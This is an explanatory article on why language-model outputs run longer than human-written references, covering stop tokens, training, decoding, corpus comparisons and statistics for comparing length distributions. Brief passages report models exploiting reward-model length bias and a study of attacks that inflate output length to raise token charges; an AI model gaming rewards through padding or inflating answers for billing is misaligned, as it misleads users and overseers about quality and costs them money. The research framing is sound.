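# Length mismatch between language-model output and human-written references

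## How a model's output gets its length

Length mismatch is the difference in length between a text that a language model generates and one that a person wrote for the same prompt. A language model is a program that answers a question or instruction by continuing the text one small piece at a time. Its answers are often longer than human ones, and they are growing. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites 2025 figures from the research group Epoch AI, in which mean output length on benchmark questions rose about 2.2-fold a year for ordinary models and about fivefold a year for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

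### Tokens and the stop token

A model's output is made up of tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Most developers build the vocabulary of tokens by byte-pair encoding. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) illustrates the procedure with the string "abcababc". The most frequent neighbouring pair is "ab", and replacing it with a new symbol, d, gives "dcddc". Replacing "dc" with e then gives "ede", which has three symbols instead of eight. On a large body of English, the same procedure yields a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. Most common words become a single token, while rarer words take several. A token count therefore differs from a word count, and two models with different vocabularies can give different counts for the same text, so a comparison of lengths has to use the same unit throughout.

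At every position, the model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text written so far. A decoding rule uses these probabilities to choose a token, which is added to the text, and the process repeats. The output ends when the rule chooses the stop token, also called the end-of-sequence token, which doesn't represent a word. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that developers train most models to produce this token. Baptista and colleagues show it in their examples from a small Qwen model. When a question asked for a plain yes or no, the model's whole output was "Yes" followed by the stop token.

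Each step in this loop either adds a token or ends the text, so the output's length is not fixed until the model generates the stop token.

### From stopping probability to length

The stopping probability is the probability that the model gives the stop token at a given position. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, give it an exact reading: after a passage x, it is the chance that the finished text is exactly x, given that the text begins with x. Let s₁, s₂ and so on be the stopping probabilities at positions 1, 2 and so on, each averaged over all the texts that have got that far. Under plain sampling, which draws every token from the model's own unaltered probabilities, a text reaches position n only by continuing at every earlier position:

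P(length ≥ n) = (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) ⋯ (1 − sₙ₋₁)

Length here counts the stop token itself. Adding up these chances over all n gives the mean length.

If the probability of stopping is 1 in 100 at every step, the mean output length is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100 tokens. If it is 1 in 150, the mean is 150 tokens. Lowering the stopping probability by a third of a percentage point therefore makes outputs 50% longer on average. Length also varies widely between repeated answers to the same prompt, which is called within-prompt variation. With a stopping probability of 1 in 100, about one output in ten ends within ten tokens and about one in seven runs past 200.

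*The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) measured stopping probabilities directly in a study of how a company that charges by the token could lengthen its models' answers. These attacks sharply lowered the mean stopping probability. Stronger or combined attacks left it in about the same range and added few further tokens.

A constant stopping probability is a simplification. In real text, the probability is close to zero in the middle of a sentence and higher where an answer could reasonably end. It also depends on the earlier text. For example, an answer introduced as a list of ten tips is unlikely to end after the fourth. Outputs can therefore become longer because the model is less likely to stop after any given passage, or because it writes more passages after which stopping is unlikely. The averages in the formula above combine both effects.

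Models also appear to carry information about how much text is still to come. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, fitted linear probes (simple predictors) to the internal states of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On natural-language datasets, the error in predicted length was 0.57 to 0.88 times that of a statistical baseline. The predicted length jumped by more than 70 tokens on average at the token "Wait", which often marks a change of mind in a reasoning text. On one model and one set of mathematics problems, shifting the internal state along the probe's direction lengthened the output, and shifting it the other way shortened it. This result matters most because a probe alone could pick up a pattern that plays no part in producing the text.

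Du and colleagues show that a model may never produce the stop token, even if the token has a positive probability at every position. In one of their constructed models, that probability shrinks exponentially with position, and about 30 percent of outputs never end. In another, it is 1/(t + 1) at position t. Every output of that model ends with probability 1, but the chance of reaching position n is 1/n, so the mean length is infinite. Du and colleagues also prove that plain sampling from any transformer, the design behind most current language models, ends with probability 1, but this result does not determine whether a typical answer has 50 tokens or 5,000.

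### How training sets the probabilities

Developers usually begin with pretraining, in which they adjust the model's parameters so that it gives high probability to a vast collection of existing text. For Meta's Llama 3 models the collection came to about 15 trillion tokens, according to Baptista and colleagues. The quantity to minimise is a sum over all positions in all the training texts:

loss = − Σ log (probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

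Where the training data mark the end of a document with a stop token, the training loss includes that token like any other. The loss increases if the model gives the stop token too little probability at the end of a document or too much elsewhere. Baptista and colleagues show that a sufficiently flexible model at the exact minimum of the loss would reproduce the conditional probabilities of the data. Plain sampling from such a model would also reproduce the lengths in the data, but those are the lengths of web pages and books, which are a poor guide to how long an answer should be.

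Fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, on a much smaller set of example prompts and answers. The model learns where an answer ends and how to match the lengths of the example answers. Pretraining and fine-tuning are both forms of likelihood training because they raise the probability of existing texts.

Preference training starts from comparisons. Human raters, or other models in their place, choose the better of two answers to a prompt, and developers fit a reward model that gives each answer a score. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, used the standard Bradley-Terry form, in which the chance that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 depends on the scores R₁ and R₂:

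P(1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

A one-point lead in the reward model's score corresponds to a 73 percent chance that a rater prefers that answer. If raters tend to choose the longer of two equally good answers, the reward model can learn to give longer answers higher scores. Length bias, the tendency to favour longer text at equal quality, can occur in human raters, automatic judges, metrics and reward models. Some methods train the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

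In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The score may come from a reward model or, for mathematics and code, from a program that checks whether the answer is correct. Training usually also penalises the model for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model. Nothing else in the objective ties the length of the output to the length of human texts. If longer answers earn higher scores on average, training will favour them, even if their length did not cause the higher scores.

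### Decoding and output caps

The same trained model can produce texts of very different lengths, depending on the decoding rule. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every position, so it stops only when that token is the stop token. In the earlier example, where the stop token has a probability of 1 in 100 at every position, plain sampling gives a mean length of 100 tokens, but greedy decoding never stops if some other token is always more probable.

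Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before a token is drawn. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, lower values favour the most probable tokens, and as the temperature approaches zero sampling turns into greedy decoding. Lowering the temperature can make the output shorter or longer. Suppose the stop token has probability 0.6 at the end of a sentence and two other tokens have 0.2 each. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares these numbers and rescales them, which raises the stopping probability to 0.82. If the stop token instead has 0.2 and the other two have 0.6 and 0.2, the same change lowers the stopping probability to 0.09. Truncation rules such as top-k, which keeps only the k most probable tokens, can remove the stop token altogether.

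Users cannot always change these settings. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* warns that the model ignores temperature and two truncation settings, top-p and top-k. Outside researchers who want to vary decoding in this way need a model that exposes its probabilities or at least its sampling controls.

Beam search extends several partial texts at once and keeps those with the highest total probability. It approximates an exact search for the single most probable text, which is infeasible because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. Exact search tends to favour short outputs because each further token multiplies a text's probability by a number no greater than one.

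An output cap ends generation after a set number of tokens, regardless of the stopping probability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a maximum of 128,000 output tokens for that model. Users can usually set a lower cap. A cap cuts the text off but does not make the model concise. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* documentation therefore distinguishes answers that ended naturally from those that reached the token limit, and advises users to raise the limit or continue the response in the second case.

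In *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026) asked the same model several times to find the least odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1. In one attempt, the model gave the correct answer after 1,478 tokens. In another, it miscalculated a remainder and ended with a wrong number after 3,032. In a third, it was still testing small primes when it hit the cap at 4,096. Jiang and colleagues treat the last case the way a medical study treats a patient who is still alive when the study closes. The true length is unknown, except that it exceeds the cap. Recording it as 4,096 would understate the mean, and dropping it would remove one of the longest answers from the sample.

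### What a reference is

A model's output is compared with a reference, which is a human-written text for the same prompt. The length ratio is the length of the output divided by the length of the reference, with both measured in the same unit. A ratio of 1.5 means that the output is 50% longer than the reference.

A ratio above 1 does not prove that the output is too long. People write under conditions that have little to do with what a reader needs. A journalist has a word limit, a forum member follows the habits of the forum, and a paid annotator who has already written forty answers that day may keep the next one short. A single reference is also only one of many answers people might have given, and a single output is one draw from the model, so some of the difference in length between them is due to chance.

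The reference may even be a different kind of text from the model's output. Each problem in MATH, the set of competition questions that Jiang and colleagues used, comes with a worked solution, which normally includes only the steps that succeeded. A reasoning model's output may also include steps that failed, as in the attempt that was still dividing by small primes when it reached the cap. Comparing the two lengths would partly measure the difference between searching for a solution and writing one up.

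### Candidate explanations

The training objective and data are one possible cause of the mismatch. A model can match its training texts well and still write more than the references if the training texts were longer. Mistral's *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that adding long reasoning traces to a chat model's fine-tuning examples improved its scores in science and mathematics, but also led it to produce excessive reflection, internal monologues and backtracking.

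Decoding also affects length. In machine translation, *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (Eikema and Aziz, 2020) found that plain samples came close to the references in length, while beam search usually gave shorter texts. Decoding can therefore produce a mismatch, though today's complaint is that outputs are too long, not too short. *Say Less, Mean Better* (2026) reports substantial token savings from adjusting the stop token during decoding, with average quality falling from 8.42 to 8.04 out of 10. This doesn't show that decoding made the answers long, because such an adjustment could shorten them whatever the cause.

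Reward design is the most suspected cause of long outputs in chat models. Singhal and colleagues traced much of the reward improvement in their 2023 experiments to longer answers. The review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) adds a second mechanism, a bias in the reinforcement-learning algorithm GRPO that lengthens outputs, especially incorrect ones. The benchmark study *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) also points to the training that follows pretraining, and argues that unnecessary length is not an inherent result of a model's scale or competence. It infers this from comparing finished models, which differ in many respects at once.

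The remaining possibility is that the references are unsuitable. In that case, some or all of the mismatch comes from the comparison, and changing the model would not be the right fix.

Training can affect output length through the likelihood objective, the example answers and the reward, and each calls for a different remedy. An experiment that rules out the decoding rule therefore doesn't show which of these is responsible. Decoding also takes place during training. Baptista and colleagues point out that pretraining and fine-tuning need no generated text, whereas reinforcement learning has to sample answers from the model to score them. The sampling settings and length cap used there affect which answers the model learns from. For answers to technical questions, one of three settings that Singhal and colleagues studied, the fine-tuned model was already writing close to the length limit,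 so it had little room to gain reward during reinforcement learning by writing more.

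## Corpus comparisons: how much longer generated texts are

Several research groups have compared the lengths of generated and human texts written for the same task. Most were studying other topics, such as cheating or peer review, and report length as a side result. In most of these comparisons the generated texts are longer, about 1.2 to 5.3 times the length of the human texts, and in a few they are shorter. The wording of the prompt matters as much as the counts, because some researchers asked for a particular length and others did not.

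### Student answers

The largest ratios come from coursework. Leinonen and Denny (2026), in *Distinguishing Artificial from Authentic*, compared answers from 913 first-year engineering students at the University of Auckland with answers from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. In one exercise, students reflected on switching from MATLAB to C, and the instructions allowed anything from several sentences to several paragraphs. Another exercise required one sentence on the readability of some code, and two more required short C functions.

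Leinonen and Denny generated 100 answers to each exercise with each of three prompts. In the plain prompt, they told the model only that its job was to generate responses to exercises. In the second, they added that the answer should look like the work of a student in an introductory programming course. In the third, they also requested typos and informal language or, for code, beginners' mistakes and poor style. The table gives mean lengths, with the length ratio in brackets.

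| Exercise | Students | Plain prompt | Student role | Student role with typos or bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | 439.7 | 2,329.4 (5.3) | 1,892.6 (4.3) | 1,577.9 (3.6) |
| One-sentence answer | 91.6 | 214.7 (2.3) | 203.7 (2.2) | 305.7 (3.3) |
| First function | 390.2 | 663.5 (1.7) | 653.6 (1.7) | 853.3 (2.2) |
| Second function | 405.7 | 676.5 (1.7) | 622.6 (1.5) | 736.5 (1.8) |

Leinonen and Denny state no unit, but the figures are presumably characters, since a one-sentence answer is unlikely to be 92 words long. On that reading, the average student reflection had roughly 75 words and the average plain-prompt reflection nearly 400. Both lengths were within the range the instructions permitted, with the students near the bottom and the model much higher. Each extra sentence takes students time, which is not a constraint for the model, so the ratio of 5.3 reflects the students'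 situation as well as the model's tendency to write at length.

The students' reflections also varied far more in length. Their standard deviation was 316.6 around a mean of 439.7, while the model's was 197.0 around a mean five times as large. Means alone don't show this kind of difference, so it is better to compare whole distributions.

Changing the prompt affected length differently across tasks. Asking for typos and informal language made the reflections about a third shorter than the plain prompt did, but made the one-sentence answers about two-fifths longer. For the functions, Leinonen and Denny removed any explanation around the generated code, because the students had submitted only code. The gap would have been larger if they had measured the full answers.

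### Peer reviews

Comparisons using reviews of scientific papers have larger samples and newer models. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had 12 models review 898 papers from the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025 at temperature 0. The models dated from July 2024 (GPT-4o mini) to May 2026 (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite). Counting only the strengths and weaknesses, human reviews averaged 155 words, while the model averages ranged from 194 words for Llama 3.3 70B to 516 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Most model averages were two to three times the human average.

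The prompt probably accounts for part of this gap. It called for three to five key strengths and three to five key weaknesses, with concrete examples from the paper and a suggestion for fixing each weakness. A model that followed it therefore had to make six to ten points. Llama's 194 words come to 19 to 32 words per point, which is brief, while Claude Haiku's 516 come to 52 to 86. All 12 models received the same instructions, so the prompt cannot explain why Claude Haiku wrote 2.7 times as much as Llama.

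The human reviews may also contain model-written text, because Li and colleagues deliberately included a conference round from after the release of ChatGPT. If using a model made those reviews longer, the true gap is wider than the measured one.

In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) analysed all 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026, which show how people use models outside an experiment. A classifier had labelled 15,899 of the reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated. These averaged 507 words, against 424 for the rest, a ratio of 1.2. The rest include reviews that people wrote with some help from a model. The reviewers' prompts are unknown, and reviewers who want to pass off a generated text as their own have a reason to keep it to an ordinary length.

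Baumann and colleagues also ran AI reviewers that Bianchi and colleagues had developed in 2025 on 60 papers from the same conference, using GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the underlying models. These reviews averaged 1,341 words, 2.6 times as many as the generated reviews that people had submitted. Baumann and colleagues attribute the length to the detailed, structured format they had specified. Compared with the mostly human reviews, the generated reviews that people submitted were 1.2 times as long, while those from the AI reviewers were 3.2 times as long.

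### When the prompt sets a length

Model-written scientific abstracts were also longer than human ones in one study, but the prompt required more words than people usually write. *Geometric Metrics and LLMs* (Yusupov, Antipina and colleagues, 2026) gave six open models the titles of scientific papers and asked for plausible abstracts of 150 to 300 words. The models' averages ranged from 159 to 279 words, or 1.2 to 2.1 times the original abstracts' average of 135.

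In a second task, the models rewrote existing abstracts for a general audience, with no length specified. Their average lengths ranged from about the human length to about 200 (Yusupov and colleagues give the unit as tokens in one place and words in another), or up to 1.5 times the human length. Even here the extra length has an obvious source, since the models were told to define technical terms and use analogies where helpful.

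Some models write less than people do when the prompt sets an upper limit on length. In *RECOM*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) collected questions posted in September 2025 on r/AskReddit, a forum for open-ended questions, and asked five open models with 7 to 10 billion parameters to answer them in under 50 words. They removed questions on which any model refused or referred to itself as an AI, leaving 11,528. The human replies averaged 19.1 words. Qwen2.5 7B averaged 11.9 words and Falcon3 10B averaged 15.1, or 0.6 and 0.8 times the human average. The other three models averaged more than the human replies, with Mistral 7B at 27.3 words, Granite 3.1 8B at 32.4 and Llama 3.1 8B at 32.8.

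All five averages are well under the limit, so the limit alone did not determine the lengths. The human baseline is also more reliable than in most such studies, because a typical question had 14 direct replies and the comparison therefore depends less on one person's habits. Length differences also affected evaluation. The precision version of BERTScore, a common automatic metric, seemed to separate the five models, with a standardised difference of up to 0.63. After Krishnappa and colleagues adjusted for response length, the largest difference was 0.09.

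Researchers can also control for length by setting a target. Sadallah, Sheikh Asadi and van der Plas (2026), in *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?*, had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and two open models write introductions for 76 published linguistics articles. They gave each model the article's content, the works cited in the original introduction and that introduction's length as a target, so that they could compare how people and models argue without differences in length affecting the comparison. This design can't show how long the models' introductions would have been without a target, but it is the right one for studying style or structure, where a difference in length could be mistaken for another kind of difference.

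### Generated papers shorter than human ones

Whole research papers are an exception, with generated papers shorter than human ones. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated a conference in which 100 human papers from ICLR competed with papers that a system built on DeepSeek models had written from the same keywords. Without appendices, the generated papers averaged 4,614.71 in length and the human papers 5,548.10, a ratio of 0.83. The study doesn't state the unit, but words would be plausible. The generated papers' sentences and paragraphs were also about a fifth shorter.

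A likely reason is that DeepSeek-V3 wrote each paper section by section from a fixed outline and had no experiments to report. Running them would have taken too long, so the system predicted the results. A human author has real, complicated results and often more material than the page limit allows. It is therefore unclear whether DeepSeek-V3 is concise over long documents or had less to write about. Either way, excess length in short answers does not necessarily carry over to long documents.

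### Excess over a minimal answer

All the comparisons so far depend on how much people happened to write. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* replaces the human text with the shortest answer that would still be correct, clear and sufficient. Its benchmark, YapBench, has 304 English prompts in three categories:

- 60 prompts give the model little or nothing to act on, such as a row of punctuation marks, "help" or a bare "42". The right response is a brief request for clarification or, after "thanks", a brief acknowledgement.
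- 126 prompts ask for a single fact, such as who wrote *1984*.
- 118 prompts ask for one line of code or one command, such as the command that counts the lines in a file.

The developers wrote a baseline answer for each prompt and cut it until removing anything more would have made it wrong or unclear. They revised or dropped prompts on which they could not agree. If B is the length of the baseline and L the length of the model's answer, both in characters, the score for one prompt is

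excess = max(0, L − B)

The count ignores formatting marks. The developers then take the median excess in each category and average the three medians, so that each category has the same weight:

YapIndex = (median for unclear input + median for facts + median for code) / 3

When the baseline is very short, the difference in length is a better measure than the ratio. If the baseline is "Canberra", the ordinary sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra." is 4.6 times as long, which sounds extreme, but only 29 characters longer.

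The developers ran every prompt as a separate conversation with no standing instructions, and at temperature 0 wherever the provider allowed it. They counted only the answer that a user would see. The rapid growth in reasoning text therefore has no direct effect on the scores. The published ranking has 76 entries, 14 of which are second entries for models that the developers ran both with and without reasoning. This selection runs from the top of the ranking to the bottom, without the reasoning variants:

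| Rank | Model | YapIndex | Unclear input | Facts | One-line code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.7 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| 2 | Kimi K2 | 44.7 | 81 | 38.5 | 14.5 |
| 3 | GPT-4 | 51.2 | 44 | 28 | 81.5 |
| 4 | GLM-4.7 | 66.3 | 138.5 | 58.5 | 2 |
| 9 | GPT-5.2 | 86.8 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 |
| 11 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 97.0 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 |
| 14 | GPT-5 | 100.7 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 |
| 30 | Gemini 3 Pro | 226.0 | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 |
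| 44 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 285.0 | 283.5 | 130 | 441.5 |
| 62 | DeepSeek V3.2 | 426.2 | 234.5 | 303 | 741 |
| 68 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 539.8 | 391 | 195.5 | 1,033 |
| 76 | GLM-4.5 | 1,427.0 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 |

The last-ranked model's index is 63 times that of the first-ranked model. Differences between neighbouring models are less meaningful because the margins of error are wide. For example, GLM-4.7 has an index of 66.3 ± 40.8, which overlaps with the scores of models ten places lower.

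A single index also hides large differences between categories. GPT-5's median excess was 8.5 characters on factual prompts but 272.5 on unclear input. Some models respond at length to meaningless prompts. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, answered "42" with a list that included Douglas Adams's novels, the atomic number of molybdenum and the baseball player Jackie Robinson's shirt number. On the coding prompts, the extra text was mostly headings, explanations and further examples around a command that was sufficient by itself.

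Turning on reasoning had little effect on some models and a large effect on others. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 97.0 to 99.2. Qwen-Plus tripled from 267.3 to 800.3, while DeepSeek V3.2 fell by half, from 426.2 to 215.0.

The evidence that chatbots have become wordier over time is weak, although the oldest model on the list has the best score. Among the 57 models with a known release date, the correlation between date and YapIndex was 0.21, so a straight-line trend accounts for about 4% of the variation. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.05 to 0.45, which includes zero. In the GLM family, the score fell sharply, from 1,427 for version 4.5 to 66.3 for version 4.7.

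The ranking also stops at the end of 2025. Its newest models are from the generation of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, so it doesn't include the leading systems of late 2026. The developers maintain a live leaderboard for later releases.

YapBench sets a stricter standard than human writing. It has no human answers to its 304 prompts, so its scores cannot be converted into length ratios. A person who answered the Canberra question in a full sentence would have an excess of 29 characters, about the same as GPT-4's median on facts. Scores in the tens are therefore compatible with ordinary politeness, but several hundred extra characters are harder to defend when the prompt asks for one fact. The benchmark doesn't check whether answers are correct, on the grounds that almost any model can get them right. It also contains no prompts that deserve a long answer, so a model could score well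 by answering every prompt curtly. The developers plan to add such prompts as a control.

### Verbosity and uncertainty

One proposed explanation is that models write more when they are unsure. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2025) call this "verbosity compensation" in *Demystify Verbosity Compensation Behavior of Large Language Models*. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* reports their finding that models often use more words than necessary even when the prompt tells them to be concise. GPT-4 did so in about half of its answers on some tasks. The verbose answers were often less accurate than the concise ones. Verbosity also rose with measures of uncertainty such as perplexity, which is higher when a model gives lower probability to the words of a text.

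The correlation does not establish that uncertainty causes the extra words, although the name suggests that it does. Hard questions could make models less certain and, separately, need longer answers. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would have to change a model's certainty while keeping the question the same.

Uncertainty about the answer cannot fully explain the extra length. The factual questions in YapBench are so easy that there is rarely reason for uncertainty, yet the median excess on them was 248 characters for Grok 4 and 805 for Qwen3 32B. When the prompt was "Who discovered penicillin?", DeepSeek V3.2 named Alexander Fleming and then, with no apparent hedging, described the contaminated dish, the later work of Howard Florey and Ernst Chain, wartime production and the Nobel Prize.

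The link between length and error may also run in the opposite direction, with the extra text causing the error. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* describes an earlier experiment by Chiang and Lee (2024) with arithmetic-style problems whose answers were already in the question. Preference-trained models still wrote out long calculations and often made mistakes in them.

### Why the ratios don't identify a cause

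The ratios of 5.3 for student reflections and 1.2 for conference reviews come from comparisons that differ in almost every respect. The first involves one model from 2024, a prompt that left the length open, and students completing a lab exercise. The second involves unknown models and prompts, and volunteer reviewers who may have edited the output. The two ratios therefore do not show how much of the difference between them comes from the models. An average over all the tasks would be no more informative, because it would depend mainly on which tasks researchers chose.

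Comparisons between models within a single study are more useful for finding a cause. Krishnappa and colleagues gave all five models the same questions, limit and decoding settings, and the longest average reply was still 2.8 times the length of the shortest. The human replies and the settings can't explain that gap, so it must come from the models. But these are finished models from different developers, so finding the cause requires an experiment that changes one part of the training or decoding and holds the rest fixed.

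## Statistical comparison of length distributions

A ratio of average lengths leaves out the spread, and it depends on the average, the unit and the texts that go into it.

### A worked example

Suppose that people answered five prompts in 40, 80, 120, 200 and 360 words, and that a model answered the same prompts, in the same order, in 180, 190, 200, 210 and 220 words. The common measures give very different impressions of these two sets:

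| Measure | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of means | 200 / 160 = 1.25 | Spread |
| Ratio of medians | 200 / 120 = 1.67 | Everything but the middle text |
| Standard deviations | about 113 and 14 words | Which set is longer |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance | 0.6 | How many words separate the sets |
| Wasserstein distance | 96 words | The direction of the difference |

The first two results differ because the 360-word answer raises the human mean but not the human median. In real data, the choice between mean and median can reverse the finding. *One Reference or Many?* (2026) reports a mean of 578 tokens and a median of 505 for human peer reviews. Reviews from one fine-tuned Llama model had a mean of 594 and a median of 465, making them slightly longer than the human ones by the mean but 8% shorter by the median. The human figures cover ten times as many papers, which may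 account for some of the difference. The mean is the right choice for estimating total text or cost, and the median for describing a typical answer.

Some researchers compute a ratio for each prompt and average the ratios. In the example, the five ratios are 4.5, 2.4, 1.7, 1.05 and 0.61. The shortest references produce the largest ratios, which pull the average up to 2.04. In *PRAIB* (2026), a benchmark of AI peer reviewing, DeepSeek's reviews listed 4.33 weaknesses on average and human reviews listed 5.58, yet the DeepSeek-to-human ratios for individual papers averaged 1.23. This can happen because a human review that lists only one or two weaknesses can push its paper's ratio far above 1, while no ratio can fall below zero.

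### Paired differences and quantiles

When each generated text has its own reference, researchers can also test the differences within pairs. Here they are 140, 110, 80, 10 and −140 words. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the differences by absolute size and sums the ranks of the positive and negative ones separately. The differences of 140 and −140 tie for the top two ranks and get 4.5 each, so the positive ranks sum to 10.5 and the only negative rank is 4.5. If each difference were equally likely to be positive or negative, a split at least this uneven would occur half the time, so these five pairs are no evidence of a consistent difference.

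With hundreds of pairs, the test can detect differences too small to matter. Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, had GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite 496 news articles without adding or omitting substantive content. The originals averaged 511 words and the rewrites 496, a mean change of −2.7%, and the p-value was below 10⁻³³. The p-value shows that the shift is consistent, but readers need the mean change to judge its size.

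Comparing quantiles shows where two length distributions differ, because it matches the shortest texts in one set with the shortest in the other, the middle with the middle, and so on. In the example, the shortest generated answer is 4.5 times as long as the shortest human one, but the longest generated answer is 0.61 times as long as the longest human one.

### Distances between whole distributions

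The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest gap, across all lengths, between the share of human texts and the share of generated texts that are that long or shorter. At 120 words, three of the five human answers are that long or shorter and none of the generated ones are, so the distance is 0.6. *You've Changed* (2025), which used the associated test to detect modified language models, points out that the test responds to differences in mean, spread or shape. The result doesn't show which of these is responsible. The distance can't exceed 1, and it equals 1 whenever every generated text is longer than every human one, whether by one word or by a thousand.

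The Wasserstein distance between two length distributions is measured in the same unit as the lengths. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) describes it as the effort of turning one distribution into the other, which depends on how much probability has to move and how far. For two sets of equal size, it equals the average absolute difference between lengths when both sets are sorted and paired in order.

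(140 + 110 + 80 + 10 + 140) / 5 = 96 words

If the longest human answer had 3,600 words instead of 360, the Wasserstein distance would rise to 744 words, while the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance would stay at 0.6. The Wasserstein distance therefore better measures how large the length differences are, but a single extreme answer can dominate it.

This distance of 96 words is larger than the 40-word gap in means because the generated texts are shorter than the references at one quantile. That quantile contributes 28 words, and the quantiles where the generated texts are longer contribute 68. The distance is the sum of these two amounts, while the gap in means is their difference. If the generated texts were longer at every quantile, the distance and the gap would be equal.

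*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) reports both mean lengths and Wasserstein distances for what users write to chatbots. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. GPT-5.2, playing a generic user, averaged 659. Its Wasserstein distance from real users was 509.6 words, almost exactly the gap in means, so its lengths were higher across practically the whole distribution. Gemma 3 averaged 309 words in the same role, 159 more than real users, but its distance was 208.8 words. By the arithmetic above, about 25 words of that distance come from quantiles where real users wrote more, most likely the longest conversations.

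### Sampling error

A bootstrap interval estimates how much the results would vary with a different set of prompts. The researcher draws prompts at random from the sample, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original, and then recalculates the measure. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, resampled papers 2,000 times this way for a measure of review content. Each draw should include all the texts for a prompt, because treating several answers to the same prompt as independent makes the interval too narrow.

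The worked example has only 3,125 possible resamples, so the interval for the ratio of means can be calculated exactly. It runs from 0.80 to 2.61. The data are therefore compatible with a model that writes anywhere from a fifth less than people to more than twice as much.

Distances also need a baseline, because even two random samples of human texts differ from each other. With five texts in each set, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance of 0.6 or more arises by chance over a third of the time. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, repeatedly drew two separate samples from the same human corpus and compared the distances between them with the distance between model and human texts. They studied 67 linguistic features and cut every text to between 400 and 440 tokens, so their results can't show differences in length, but the same procedure would work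 for length.

### Choosing what to count

Measuring length in characters instead of words can reverse the direction of a small difference. In the rewriting experiment by Cekini and colleagues, the rewrites had 2.7% fewer words but about 3% more letters, because average word length rose from 4.95 to 5.25 characters. For larger differences, the unit changes the size of the difference but not its direction. Li and colleagues found averages of 5.80 characters per word in human conference reviews and 6.61 in those by GPT-5 mini, so that model's length ratio is 14% higher in characters than in words.

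Many providers count a reasoning model's hidden reasoning as output. If a model reasons for 1,800 tokens and then shows a 200-token answer, its length ratio against a 200-token reference is 1 for the visible text and 10 for the total. The visible text is the right basis for comparison with human writing, but the total matters for cost.

Formatting marks inflate the measured length of model output. A program that splits text at spaces counts the hyphen before each list item as a word, and a character count includes asterisks, table borders and the web addresses behind links. People who type into a plain text box rarely produce these, so researchers should remove them from both sets of texts or measure the text as a reader sees it.

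The choice of which passages to count can matter even more. Fichtl and colleagues had GPT-5 fill in each field of the ICLR review form separately, and its reviews averaged 3,447 words, compared with 454 for human reviews, a ratio of 7.6. *PRAIB* counted only the strengths and weaknesses and found a ratio of 2.7 for GPT-5. The prompts and papers also differed, so the choice of passages explains only part of the difference.

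An output cap lowers the mean and makes the lengths look more uniform. If a cap of 200 words applied to the generated answers in the worked example, the last three would all have 200 words. The mean would fall from 200 to 194 and the standard deviation from 14 to 8, while the median would stay at 200. A cap generally doesn't change the quantiles below it, which is a reason to prefer them when some outputs are incomplete. Limits on individual messages have a similar effect. Liu and colleagues found that a model called UserLM matched real users most closely, with a Wasserstein distance of 60.4 words, but they regenerated any message of fewer than 3 or more than 25 words.

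### Whether generated lengths are bunched

In most of the available comparisons, generated passages vary less in length than human ones. In *Who Thinks First?* (2026), essays by people working without AI had a median length of 248 words and a standard deviation of 103, while a model's essays written to the same instruction had a median of 496 and a standard deviation of 38. Generated texts varied more in a few comparisons, including *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025). The table gives means and standard deviations, with the standard deviation as a share of the mean in brackets.

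| Texts | Human | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR reviews by GPT-5, words (Fichtl and colleagues) | 454 ± 230 (0.51) | 3,447 ± 258 (0.07) |
| *Nature Communications* reviews by Llama 4 Scout, words (Fichtl and colleagues) | 550 ± 362 (0.66) | 992 ± 408 (0.41) |
| Conference reviews by DeepSeek, characters (*PRAIB*) | 1,419 ± 845 (0.60) | 1,385 ± 270 (0.19) |
| Conference reviews by OpenReviewer, characters (*PRAIB*) | 1,419 ± 845 (0.60) | 1,984 ± 1,577 (0.79) |
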